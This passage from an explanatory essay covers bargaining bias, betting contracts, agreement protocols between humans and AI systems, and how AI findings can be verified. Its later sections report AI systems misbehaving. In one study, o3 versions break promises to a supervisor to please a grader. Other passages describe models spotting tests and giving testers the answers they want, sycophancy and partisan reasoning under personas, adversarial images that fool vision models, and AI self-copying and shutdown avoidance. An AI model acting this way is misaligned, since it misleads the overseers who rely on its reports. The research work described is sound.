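1. Each student guessed how much a judge had awarded the motorcyclist, and earned a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000.
2. Each also said what settlement would be fair from the point of view of a neutral third party.
3. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes, both made a sealed offer. If the offers overlapped, they settled at the midpoint. If not, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and they tried again.
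4. If they never settled, the motorcyclist received the judge's award of $30,560, and each side's fees came to $25,000. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money.

The researchers varied only when the students learned which side they were on. Half knew before they opened the file. The others learned just before the negotiation, after they had read the file, guessed the award and judged what was fair.

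| | Knew their side before reading | Learned it after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount by which the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's | About $18,600 | About $6,900 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 28% | 6% |

The gap in the right-hand column must be chance, since those students did not yet know whose side they would take. The bias can affect even judgements of fairness. In an earlier experiment with the same case, 160 students took the part of plaintiff or defendant. The plaintiffs' guesses about the award averaged $14,527 more than the defendants', and their ideas of a fair settlement averaged $17,709 more, although the question about fairness had asked for a neutral view. These differences are large compared with an award of $30,560.

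All the students read the same file, had the same money at stake and knew their roles by the time they negotiated. The only difference was that some learned whether they were plaintiff or defendant before reading the file, and others learned afterwards. Learning their roles first made students several times more likely to end up before the judge. Having the same information, and knowing that they both had it, therefore did not ensure that two students would interpret it the same way. Autor notes that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the researchers accounted for how far apart the two students' views were. Little and Nunnari used the same comparison to detect motive in political judgements.

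The different guesses do not fully explain why pairs failed to settle. In a standard economic model by Steven Shavell, a case goes to trial only if the plaintiff's expected award exceeds the defendant's expected loss by at least their combined legal costs (Gallice 2011, *Self-serving biased reference points*). Here a pair that never settled paid $50,000 in legal costs, or $25,000 each. Suppose the plaintiff expects an award of $40,000 and the defendant expects $21,400. After fees, the plaintiff would keep $15,000 and the defendant would pay $46,400, so both should prefer any early settlement between those figures. Yet more than a quarter of the pairs with roughly this gap failed to settle. Some may have refused offers they considered unfair. Others may have waited for the opponent to give way until they had already run up the fees and going to the judge cost nothing more.

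In another bargaining experiment, reported in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), people negotiated under the threat of a costly strike. Strikes lasted longer when the two sides' ideas of a fair outcome were more biased in their own favour. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes the same bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. This field evidence is less secure, because a union that names well-paid districts as the proper comparison may be using a bargaining tactic rather than stating what it believes.

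Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the original experiment on computers and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their role before reading. But the effect was much smaller, and one of their statistical analyses favoured no effect. They still regard the replication as a success, partly because how people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the difference in settlements. The direction of the original result therefore looks more reliable than its size, a jump from 6% to 28%.

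Listing the weaknesses in one's own case can reduce the bias. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the accident case to 49 pairs of business students, all of whom knew from the start which side they were on. Half had to list their weaknesses before they guessed the award.

| | No list | Listed their own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
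| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Combined legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

In earlier research, merely telling people about the bias did not help. They expected their opponent to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

Stark and Milyavsky tried a similar exercise with 468 law students. It reduced bias in the students' predictions but not in their views of what was fair. Stark and Milyavsky also cite a study in which such an exercise did not reduce overconfidence among practising lawyers with real cases. If the towns' lawyers each wrote down the weak points in their own case, they might come closer to agreeing on how a court would rule on the dam, but they could still disagree about how much compensation the fishermen deserve.

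### Opponents who seem wrong

People may also be less willing to deal with someone who disagrees with them about a fact. Molnar and Loewenstein found that people are more disturbed by beliefs they think are incorrect than by beliefs that are merely different. They also asked whether people would avoid those who hold incorrect beliefs. Participants gave their views on subjects such as climate change and policing, then saw an invented social media post that took the opposite view. The more certain they were that its author was wrong, the more they said they would distrust, avoid or block that person. Their certainty that the author's belief differed from their own did not predict avoidance.

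Molnar and Loewenstein suggest three reasons why other people's false beliefs bother us. Such beliefs can lead to decisions that harm others, threaten the sense that everyone lives in the same world, and make the person who holds them seem biased or irrational. The third is especially bad for a negotiation. If people downstream conclude that their neighbours cannot or will not see what the dam has done, they have little reason to expect those neighbours to honour an agreement about it.

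The study measured what people said they would do about a stranger online. Neighbouring towns can't block each other, and they have good reasons to keep talking. Still, the study suggests that a campaign to prove the other side wrong could reduce the goodwill needed for a deal. The towns might do better with a deal that doesn't require either to admit a mistake.

### Deals that make use of disagreement

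Suppose two people have to divide $1. One gives some future event a probability of 0.9, and the other gives it 0.1. They could split the money evenly and get $0.50 each. Or they could sign a contract that pays the full dollar to the first person if the event happens and to the second if it does not. The first expects $0.90 from the contract. The second thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the event will not happen, and so also expects $0.90. Both prefer the contract because they disagree. If both gave the event a probability of 0.5, each would expect $0.50 from the contract, the same as from the even split but with more risk.

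People who dislike risk need a larger disagreement before they stake everything. Suppose each person values an amount of money at its square root, so that half the sum is worth about 0.71. At probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the contract is worth 0.9 to each. At 0.7 and 0.3, it is worth only 0.70, so they would choose the even split. But a smaller bet that gives 80% of the money to whoever is right and 20% to the other would be worth about 0.76 to each, so they could still gain from disagreeing.

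The towns could use such a contract to pay for an experiment. Suppose opening the gates for two summers would cost the upstream town a million dollars in lost electricity. People downstream are 80% sure that the trout would recover, and people upstream are 80% sure that they would not. The towns agree that the downstream town will pay for the lost electricity if the trout do not recover, and the upstream town will bear the loss if they do. Each town then expects to pay 200,000 dollars on average, compared with 500,000 dollars if they split the cost equally.

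These expectations can't both be right, because the experiment costs $1 million and the two towns together expect to pay only $400,000. The contract gets the gates opened, which neither town may have agreed to pay for otherwise, and the result would be evidence for both, although the contract itself creates no electricity or fish. The contract also has to depend on an event that neither town can influence, so the trial must be protected against the upstream town closing the gates at night or the downstream town adding trout from a hatchery.

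Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) extended this reasoning from a single bet to a long series of shared decisions in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. They consider two parties with different beliefs and different aims who must agree on one policy in advance. A policy is efficient (economists say Pareto optimal) if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, where each judges by its own beliefs. Efficient policies maximise a weighted sum of what the two parties expect to gain:

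*w*<sub>D</sub> × (downstream's expected benefit) + *w*<sub>U</sub> × (upstream's expected benefit).

Each expected benefit is itself a sum over everything that might happen, in which a party multiplies each benefit by the probability it gives to that outcome. If the trout recover, a benefit to the downstream town therefore counts with weight *w*<sub>D</sub> × 0.8, and a benefit to the upstream town with weight *w*<sub>U</sub> × 0.2. An efficient policy has to go on using those weights after the event has happened. In general,

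new ratio of weights = old ratio × (probability downstream gave to what happened / probability upstream gave to it).

This has the same form as the odds version of Bayes' theorem, but it determines whose interests the policy serves instead of what anyone believes. If the towns begin with equal weights and the trout recover, the ratio becomes 4 to 1 in favour of the downstream town. After three such successes it would be 64 to 1, and the policy would give the upstream town less than 2% of the weight.

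Both towns would accept this at the start, because each expects to predict better than the other. By their own estimates, both would do worse under a policy that always gave them equal weight, just as they did under the even split, though such a policy might seem fairer. If the towns had the same beliefs, the fraction would always be 1 and the weights would never change.

The policy may badly hurt people whose predictions turn out wrong. People upstream need electricity for their hospital just as much after three wrong predictions as before, yet the policy now gives their needs almost no weight. They may have predicted badly only because nobody had shown them good records. They would also want to renegotiate as soon as they began to lose, so the policy is of little use unless something binds them to it. A town might also misstate its forecasts to get better terms, as the biased biologist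 did with the river commission.

The towns could reduce the harm by guaranteeing each side a minimum, such as enough power for the hospital and enough water for spawning, and letting the predictions affect only the rest. This is less efficient, since each town could expect to gain more from a larger stake. But that measure of efficiency relies on both towns' beliefs, at least one of which must be wrong, and a town that could lose its hospital has good reason to want the guarantee.

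### Fixing the test before the result

Contracts like these work only if both sides accept the test before they know the result. Several procedures aim to get the same advance agreement without putting money at stake.

In environmental disputes, mediators use joint fact-finding, in which the opponents decide together what they need to know and whom to ask. Alice Shorett, who founded a mediation company, describes the method in EDR Blog's *Better together* (2022). Before the talks begin, a mediator asks each participant what everyone should understand, what sources would help, and who should be involved. The group then helps write questions for a panel of experts whose opinions cover the full range of the participants' views. Everyone hears the same answers and can question any of the experts.

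Shorett has seen joint fact-finding applied to old forests, airport noise and radioactive waste. She says opinions often turn out to be closer than anybody expected, and that where experts still differ, people at least learn why. She is reporting her experience as a practitioner, without a comparison group, and people who agree to joint fact-finding may already be readier to compromise than those who go to court. The bargaining experiment is also a reason for caution, since two sides can hear the same panel and draw different conclusions. To avoid this, the towns should agree before the panel sits on how to interpret each possible answer.

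There is experimental evidence that the purpose of a discussion affects what people share in it. In *Dialogue vs. Debate*, Wald, Apalkova and colleagues asked pairs to choose a job candidate, and gave the two members somewhat different information without telling them it differed. They told some pairs to try to understand each other's opinions, and others to try to convince each other. The pairs trying to understand each other shared more information and chose better candidates. However, both members of a pair presumably wanted the best candidate, whereas the towns want different things from the river.

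Scientists who disagree can use a procedure that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called adversarial collaboration. They design a study together, often with a neutral colleague as referee, and publish the result jointly. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. In 2023 they agreed that happiness keeps rising with income for most people but levels off among the unhappiest fifth, a pattern neither had noticed alone.

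Such collaborations do not always settle the matter. After supporters of two theories of consciousness had committed to predictions, a large consortium tested the theories on brain recordings from 256 people. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted important predictions of each theory. Supporters on both sides kept their theories and argued about how much the failed predictions mattered. It is harder to agree on how much of a theory to give up after a failed prediction than to agree in advance on what to measure.

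In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tried the method on the question of whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. No experiment can settle that question soon. The institute had 11 people who were concerned about the risk from AI and 11 who were sceptical spend eight weeks reading, discussing and looking for the sources of their disagreement.

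| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, median probability | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group, median probability | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Ratio of the two groups' odds | About 330 | About 210 |

Both groups moved slightly towards each other, but the odds given by the concerned group were still about 210 times those given by the sceptics. After eight weeks, participants could describe the other side's position well, so they did not seem to be misunderstanding each other. They also agreed on more than the table shows. Both groups thought that very powerful AI would probably exist by 2100, and their estimates for serious harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at about 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. They differed mainly over how quickly things could go wrong and how well people would respond. These differences reflected different habits of judgement,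 since the sceptics placed more weight on how rarely such drastic changes have happened.

The institute also looked for near-term questions whose answers would narrow the disagreement between the groups. The best it found was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about a twentieth of the gap on average. Even a "yes" would have changed many sceptics' forecasts little, because they thought such an AI would still be a long way from causing a catastrophe.

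That question could still resolve "yes" until 2030, but an earlier tournament run by the same institute included a shorter-term question that has already been resolved. In 2022, the institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. AI systems did it in July 2025. Under the rule for shifting weights, this result alone would multiply the experts' influence relative to the superforecasters' by 3.7.

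Both groups had nevertheless thought it very unlikely, and they also underestimated AI progress on other questions. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their forecasts of catastrophe, so neither the sceptics nor the worried participants could claim that the better forecasters were on their side. The tests had shown who was better at predicting the next three years, but the participants had never agreed on what that would imply about the rest of the century.

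## Can humans and AI systems agree on facts and cooperate?

A person and an AI system usually have less in common at the start than the two towns do. They perceive the world differently and have learned from different material, and the person may have little idea what goals the system acquired in training. Suppose the river commission buys an AI model that makes daily forecasts of the oxygen level in the water below the dam. The model has learned from records of thousands of rivers, while the commission's engineer has walked this one for twenty years. Each could improve the other's forecasts if they can reach an agreement that reflects both the model's data and the engineer's experience.

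### Agreement without a common prior

Aumann's theorem and Aaronson's bound both assume a common prior, which an engineer and a machine are unlikely to have. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops this assumption. His agents each have their own prior over the possible states of the world, and they take turns stating their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1. They agree once their estimates are within ε of each other with probability greater than 1 − δ. So ε is the gap they will tolerate, and δ is the risk they accept of ending up further apart than that. For one task and two agents, Nayebi's bound is on the order of

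D + 1/(ε²δ²)

messages, where D is the number of possible states.

The two terms correspond to two stages of the conversation. In the first, messages rule out possibilities until a single prior could have produced both agents' current beliefs. In the second, which lasts for the rest of the conversation, the agents reason as if they had always shared that prior.

If ε and δ are both 0.10, the second term is 10,000, however complicated the river is. The first term is the problem because it depends on how many states the river can be in. Ten yes-or-no facts about the river allow 1,024 possible states, thirty allow more than a billion, and each further fact doubles the number.

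Nayebi then adds random noise to the messages, as a crude stand-in for agents that obscure their intentions. He also limits the agents' computing power, so they have to estimate each other's beliefs by sampling. This moves D into the exponent. With ε at 0.10, a single additional state multiplies that part of the bound by more than 25 billion. In his illustration with only one possible state, the bound is a number with 26 billion digits. Two agents who know that only one state is possible have nothing to disagree about, so that number mainly shows how loose the bound is.

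All these figures are upper limits. The best lower limit Nayebi proves for one task and two agents is on the order of log(1/ε) bits, which is only a handful, so nobody has shown that the amount of communication must grow with D. His lower limit grows with the number of tasks and the number of agents, which is a reason to be selective about both. He suggests that agreement may be more practical when the task is small or the agents' beliefs are easy to sample. He also thinks that models trained largely on human writing may have priors fairly close to people's.

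The first stage also has a weak point. Nayebi assumes that as long as two agents disagree, some message will soon surprise one of them and rule out a possibility. But if the towns have seen the same reports and differ only in their priors, each can work out the other's estimate in advance, and hearing it rules out nothing. The argument therefore works for agents who still have private evidence to exchange, but it does not resolve a disagreement that comes from priors alone.

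### A track record in place of rationality

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) requires less of both sides. Its example is a doctor who works with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has met, but only the doctor can see how a patient reacts to touch. Each day the model makes a forecast, the doctor replies with her own, and they take turns revising until their forecasts are within ε of each other. Both then learn the actual outcome.

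Both sides need to be calibrated, but neither needs a prior. When a calibrated forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.70, it happens on 70% of those days. The protocol requires each side to be calibrated even on just the days when the other side has given a particular forecast immediately before, a condition called conversation calibration. For example, on days when the model has just forecast 0.60 and the doctor then forecasts 0.80, the event must happen 80% of the time.

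This condition is enough to end the conversation. On the days in the example, the model's forecast of 0.60 has an average squared error of 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20, and the doctor's forecast of 0.80 has one of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The improvement, 0.04, is the square of the gap between the two forecasts. Each reply that differs from the last forecast by more than ε therefore reduces the squared error by more than ε² on average. If the two sides still disagree by more than ε on more than a fraction δ of days, the error averaged over all days falls by more than δε² in that round. The average error is always between 0 and 1, so this can happen in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds.

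With ε and δ at 0.10, the limit is 1,000 rounds. If the two sides tell each other only which treatment they would choose, the limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds. In that version, they agree when each thinks the other's choice is at most ε worse than its own.

Unlike Nayebi's bound, these limits do not depend on how many states the world could be in. However, the guarantee holds for most days, not for any particular patient, and it requires a long series of forecasts with known outcomes. The commission could use the protocol for daily oxygen forecasts, but not to settle what killed the fish, because no later observation will show whether that answer is right. Collina and colleagues prove that an efficient procedure can make any predictive model approximately conversation-calibrated, but the procedure cannot be applied to a doctor.

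Two sides can also agree without pooling what they know, like the two people who each rolled a die. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) uses similar calibration conditions to study when agreement combines both sides' information. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) extends the question to a network of agents that each learn only once and then pass on their predictions.

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show how much can get lost when agents exchange only decisions. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob must answer a yes-or-no question from three clues, and what each clue means depends on the ones before it. Alice has the first and third clues, and Bob has the second. In one possible case, the conversation goes like this:

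| Speaker | If they exchange probabilities of "yes" | If they exchange only answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.70 | Yes |
| Bob | 0.55 | Yes |
| Alice | 0.45 | Yes |

If Alice and Bob exchange probabilities, they use every clue and choose "no". If they exchange only answers, Bob says "yes" whichever way his clue points, so Alice learns nothing from him and cannot interpret her last clue. They immediately agree on "yes", the less likely answer. In this example, exchanging only answers leads to the worse choice a quarter of the time.

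Shi and colleagues also tested language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on mazes, giving each model a different view. When the models stated probabilities in words, they often did no better than when they named only a move. Models can be overconfident or underconfident, and they can shift towards what the previous speaker said, which is called sycophancy. However, results improved consistently when the researchers used past outcomes to correct the stated probabilities.

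Such a correction works because a regular bias can be undone. Suppose a model's evidence supports 0.55, but the model adds half of the last speaker's distance from 0.50. If the last speaker said 0.70, the model reports 0.65, and anyone who knows the habit can subtract 0.10. The commission could likewise correct a biologist who always added 0.1. The engineer can therefore treat a model's "70%" as evidence once she knows how often such statements have been right on similar questions.

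### Do language models have beliefs to share?

Konigsberg objects in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* that Aumann's theorem cannot apply to language models because they have no beliefs in the sense it requires. A language model generates text by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of a word. It may write that there is a 70% chance of rain because that sentence is a likely continuation, without having assigned rain a probability of 0.70. When it seems to change its mind in a debate, it has only received a longer text and computed a new reply.

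Konigsberg therefore distinguishes genuine disagreement, which comes from people having different evidence, from pseudo-disagreement, which comes from chance or from differences in how models were built. The clearest case of pseudo-disagreement is a single model giving two different answers to the same question. The world is the same in both runs, so the difference between the answers is not evidence about it.

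Konigsberg may be right about Aumann's theorem, but a source of evidence does not need to have beliefs. Both towns use readings from an oxygen meter, which has none. If a model blames the dam in 80% of the cases where a dam is at fault and in 20% of the others, that answer has a likelihood ratio of 4, regardless of the model's internal workings. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without having beliefs, because calibration is measured by comparing forecasts with outcomes.

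Models can also have different evidence, as in the maze experiments, where each model saw something the other did not. Konigsberg argues that differences in training don't count as private information because they are differences in how a model turns questions into answers. But a biologist's education also changes how she answers questions, and it is one of the main reasons to consult her. If one model has learned from fishery reports that another never saw, their disagreement may be a sign that those reports matter.

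Even variation between runs can be useful. Shi and colleagues sometimes ran a model several times and sent its partner the share of runs that favoured each move. If a model identifies the dam as the cause in nine runs out of ten, that is a different signal from five out of ten.

Konigsberg's warning is most useful against counting the same evidence many times. If ten runs of a model all identify the dam as the cause, and each result has a likelihood ratio of 4, treating them as independent would multiply the odds by about a million. If all ten repeat one mistake from the model's training, the right multiplier is still about 4. The same problem arose when the second biologist copied the first one's figures.

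### Seeing different things

An engineer and a model may pick up different features from the same picture. In 2023 the neuroscientist Jenelle Feather and colleagues searched for images and sounds that a neural network treats as the same but people do not. They recorded the activity that a natural image produced at one stage of a network, then adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same activity. The network classified the adjusted noise the same way as the original image. When people sorted these images into 16 categories, they often did little better than chance (about 6%) if the images had been matched at a late stage of a standard network.

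Other networks also usually failed to recognise these images, so each network had its own blind spots. If the commission uses a model to count trout on film, it can therefore check the count by having a differently built model count them too and a person look at the frames on which the two disagree. The problem is rarer in practice than in the experiment, because the researchers built the images deliberately. Ordinary film of a river seldom contains anything like them, although someone who wanted to fool the commission could build them too.

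Researchers can also bring a model's sense of what resembles what closer to people's. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues used people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures to retrain several vision models. On broad distinctions between kinds of things, the models had matched people's choices between 36% and 57% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 33%. After retraining, they matched between 66% and 69% of the time. People matched one another about 62% of the time. (A model can do better than that if it has learned the most popular answer.)

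Retraining a model to use "similar" roughly as people do makes its descriptions easier for people to interpret, but it doesn't make them true. People and the retrained model could share an illusion, as people with the same visual system share the Müller-Lyer illusion, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence that the descriptions are true.

### What a model has learned to please

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what its developers intended or whatever the grader rewards. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, just as Ann and Ben gave the pollster the same answer for different reasons.

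Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models learned about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

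| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise if the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions became more likely to side specifically with the grader. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, which suggests that they had not simply absorbed the documents better. The researchers also measured another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, and a version of it that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

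The researchers changed what a model had learned about the world, and it then acted differently on a task whose instructions had not changed. These results are evidence against the claim that nothing in a language model works like a belief. The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others, and the results do not show how o3 behaves after safety training.

How much a model's reports can be relied on depends partly on what the model has learned about how they will be scored. Suppose a model always reports success when a repair has worked, and falsely reports success after a failed repair as often as the late version of o3 broke its promise. If the model has learned that the grader rewards honesty, that rate is 9%, and a report of success has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.09, or about 11. If it has learned that the grader rewards finished work, the rate is 87% and the ratio is 1/0.87, or about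 1.15, so the same report is almost no evidence that the repair worked. These ratios are only an illustration, because the study measured broken promises. But they suggest that the commission should ask how the developer scored reports during training, and whether anybody checked them against the facts.

### Models that play a partisan

A model can also take on a political identity if a user or an operator gives it one. In a 2025 study, Dash and colleagues told eight language models to answer as people with particular political or social identities. Some tasks, including the gun-control table, came from research on motivated numeracy. Models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. Telling the models to avoid bias did little to help.

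Without a persona, models do not seem to follow the human pattern. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) used ten models to repeat four studies of political opinion, which had involved 8,558 people. In one of the original studies, people who expected to have to justify their party membership moved closer to their party's position on an energy law. Pate and colleagues gave the models the same texts and questions, then compared how the average answers of people and models varied across each study's conditions. Their measure is 1 when two sets of results are in the same order, −1 when the order is reversed, and 0 when they are unrelated.

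No model's answers had a strong positive correlation with people's. The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in one study, and the same model scored −0.26 in another. Models' ratings of argument strength also differed from people's. Several models declined to answer so often that the researchers had to exclude them from some comparisons, and they had to exclude Claude 4.5 Haiku from all four comparisons of opinions.

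The two findings are compatible, because a model with no assigned party has no party to be loyal to. Pate and colleagues' result does not show that models without a persona are neutral. A model could be unaffected by the cues that sway people and still lean left or right, and the paper cites several studies that found a left-leaning bias. Most of the models tested were small or from earlier generations, so newer ones may behave differently.

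A report from a model with a persona is therefore more like a partisan's testimony than an instrument reading. If the upstream council's assistant has instructions to speak as a loyal resident, people downstream should discount its interpretation of an oxygen table. They can also do something they could never do with a human witness, which is to give the same table to the same model with no persona, or with a downstream one, and see whether the answer changes. If all three versions agree, the persona probably did not produce the answer, though they could still share a mistake.

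### The origin of the curve seeds

Sometimes a person can accept what an AI system has found without trusting the system at all. One example involves ECDSA, a widely used standard for digital signatures, which let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The standard relies on mathematical objects called elliptic curves. Each curve in this example has a published number, called a seed, which a scrambling function turns into part of the curve's definition.

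The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and the US standards agency adopted the curves in 2000. If the NSA secretly knew how to break some rare kind of curve, it could have tried seeds until one produced a curve of that kind. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thought this implausible but wanted to settle the matter. *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* describes the reward he and other donors offered in 2023 for the origin of five seeds, which was $12,288, or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity. The best lead was a second-hand account that Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who had produced the seeds, remembered scrambling a joking sentence about deserving a raise. He could not recover the exact words before he died.

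In October 2026 an internal Claude model found a different answer in less than half an hour, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes the method:

1. The model guessed that the NSA had used an ordinary random number generator from the 1990s, and wrote a program to compare 34 possibilities with the published seeds.
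2. In several seeds, the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero, a known trait of a generator called lrand48. This had a 1 in 5,810 probability of happening by chance.
3. From the bits that survived in the seeds, the model reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to its starting point.
4. The starting points turned out to be clock times between May 1997 and April 1998. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, came from a run that began on 16 August 1997, and was the 1,842nd candidate in that run.

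Anyone can start the generator at those times and check whether it produces the seeds. *P-256 und die NSA* (news.at) reports that all 160 bits of each explained seed match, and that Anthropic published the code. Valsorda reproduced the result, as he reported in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026), and the prize went to a charity that helps secure websites.

The match is almost certainly not a coincidence. Suppose someone tried every second from 1970 to 2000 with 34 generators and took 10,000 candidates from each run. That would be about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> attempts, out of about 1.5 × 10<sup>48</sup> possible 160-bit numbers. The chance that any attempt would match a given seed by accident is about 2 in 10<sup>34</sup>. Someone who initially gave Claude's explanation a one-in-a-million chance of being right should still end up practically certain of it.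 Because the evidence is the match itself, readers don't need to trust Claude, Anthropic or the NSA.

The finding also makes a hidden weakness less plausible but doesn't rule it out. The NSA could have rerun the program at different times until it produced a curve the agency could break. But a year has only about 32 million seconds, so this would probably work only if at least one curve in roughly 32 million were weak. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had already argued that even with a free choice of seeds, the NSA would have needed a class of weak curves too large for outside researchers to have missed. The origins of one other seed and some other published values are still unknown.

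Readers cannot use the seeds to check how long Claude took or whether anyone had given it a hint, and have to take Anthropic's word for both. Anthropic gains from an impressive story about Claude, so a sceptic could accept everything about the seeds and still doubt how quickly Claude found their origin. Searchers had also spent years looking in the wrong direction because of people's honest but mistaken memories.

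### Machine-checked proofs and harder cases

Mathematical proofs can work the same way if the author writes them in a formal language, such as Lean, that a computer can check. A small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. The reader has to trust that program and read the statement of the theorem, but does not have to follow the proof or know who wrote it.

In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain that it was correct. Hales and his collaborators then wrote a formal version, which computers finished checking in 2014. AI systems now write formal proofs too, and the check is equally reliable whether the author is a person or an AI system, even one that would have cheated if it could.

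A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what its readers think it means, or that its assumptions hold outside mathematics. An AI model could prove that certain equations imply the dam will deprive the trout of oxygen, and both towns could accept the proof but disagree about whether the equations describe the river.

Many useful claims can be checked only with more effort. Anthropic uses Claude models to find security flaws in open-source software. Because some findings may be false alarms, outside security firms help validate them before anyone reports them to the software's maintainers. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 that had been fixed, or about 12%. Maintainers can test reported flaws themselves, so disbelief is probably not the main obstacle to fixing them, but somebody still has to do the repairs. Other results depend on expert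 judgement. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes attacks that Anthropic's researchers found with Claude on one proposed signature scheme and on a weakened form of a common cipher. Academics whom Anthropic consulted confirmed the attacks, and readers who cannot follow the mathematics have to rely on those academics.

Some claims, such as forecasts for the end of the century and a model's account of its own aims, cannot yet be checked in any of these ways. A model's good record on other questions supports such claims only if the model behaves the same way when nobody can check. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised an experiment as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted. Spot checks are therefore much more informative when a model cannot tell which answers will be checked.

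### Cooperation and honesty on both sides

How much honesty an arrangement needs depends on what is left once people have checked what they can:

| Claim | How to check it | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| These clock times produced the seeds | Run the generator and compare the bits | Nothing about the seeds' origin |
| This theorem is true | Run the proof checker | That the formal statement has the intended meaning |
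| This program has a flaw | Trigger the flaw | That the finder has not kept other flaws back |
| Oxygen will be low tomorrow | Compare many past forecasts with readings | That the forecaster will go on forecasting in the same way |
| This model shares its developers' aims | Experiments give partial evidence | Most of the claim |

The commission could buy answers of the first two kinds even from a system it did not trust at all. The third kind is harder, because a system looking for flaws can tell the truth about every flaw it reports and still hide the worst one, as the dam's operator did with his three good readings. Checking the reported flaws would not reveal the omission.

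Joint forecasting requires honesty from the engineer as well as from the model. If she consistently exaggerates her estimates to pull the forecast her way, the model can learn to correct for it. But if she exaggerates only when a low reading would embarrass the commission, her numbers will mislead the model on the days that matter most, and the agreed forecast will be worse even though the model is working correctly.

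People also need to be believable when they want a model to disclose something only it can reveal. Suppose a developer promises not to penalise a model for reporting that it cheated on a task. The model acts to increase its reward, and reporting gains it 2 points if the developer keeps the promise and loses it 1 point otherwise. It will report only if it assigns a probability of more than one-third to the developer keeping the promise. Even a developer who intends to keep the promise will therefore learn nothing if the model has good reason to expect a trick.

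Models may well have reasons to doubt what people tell them. Developers test them with invented situations, and Højmark and colleagues trained theirs on false documents, partly because they expected a model to disbelieve the same claims, or suspect a test, if it read them in its instructions. These methods are valuable for finding dangerous behaviour, but later models may read about them in training, which would give those models further reason for doubt.

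A model also can't easily check a promise, because people control almost everything it reads and can show it a forged document as easily as a real one. A digital signature could prove that a message came from the developer, but if the model checks the signature with a software tool, it has to trust that tool. Even a valid signature would not show that the developer will keep the promise.

As with people, a record of kept promises may do more. In 2025 the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered a Claude model compensation if it openly objected to its training instead of pretending to go along with it, and they followed through when it objected. Developers could build on this by reserving one clearly marked channel for offers to models, never using it for tests, and publishing what they promised and did. Outsiders could then check the record, and later models could learn about it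 from many sources outside the developer's control.
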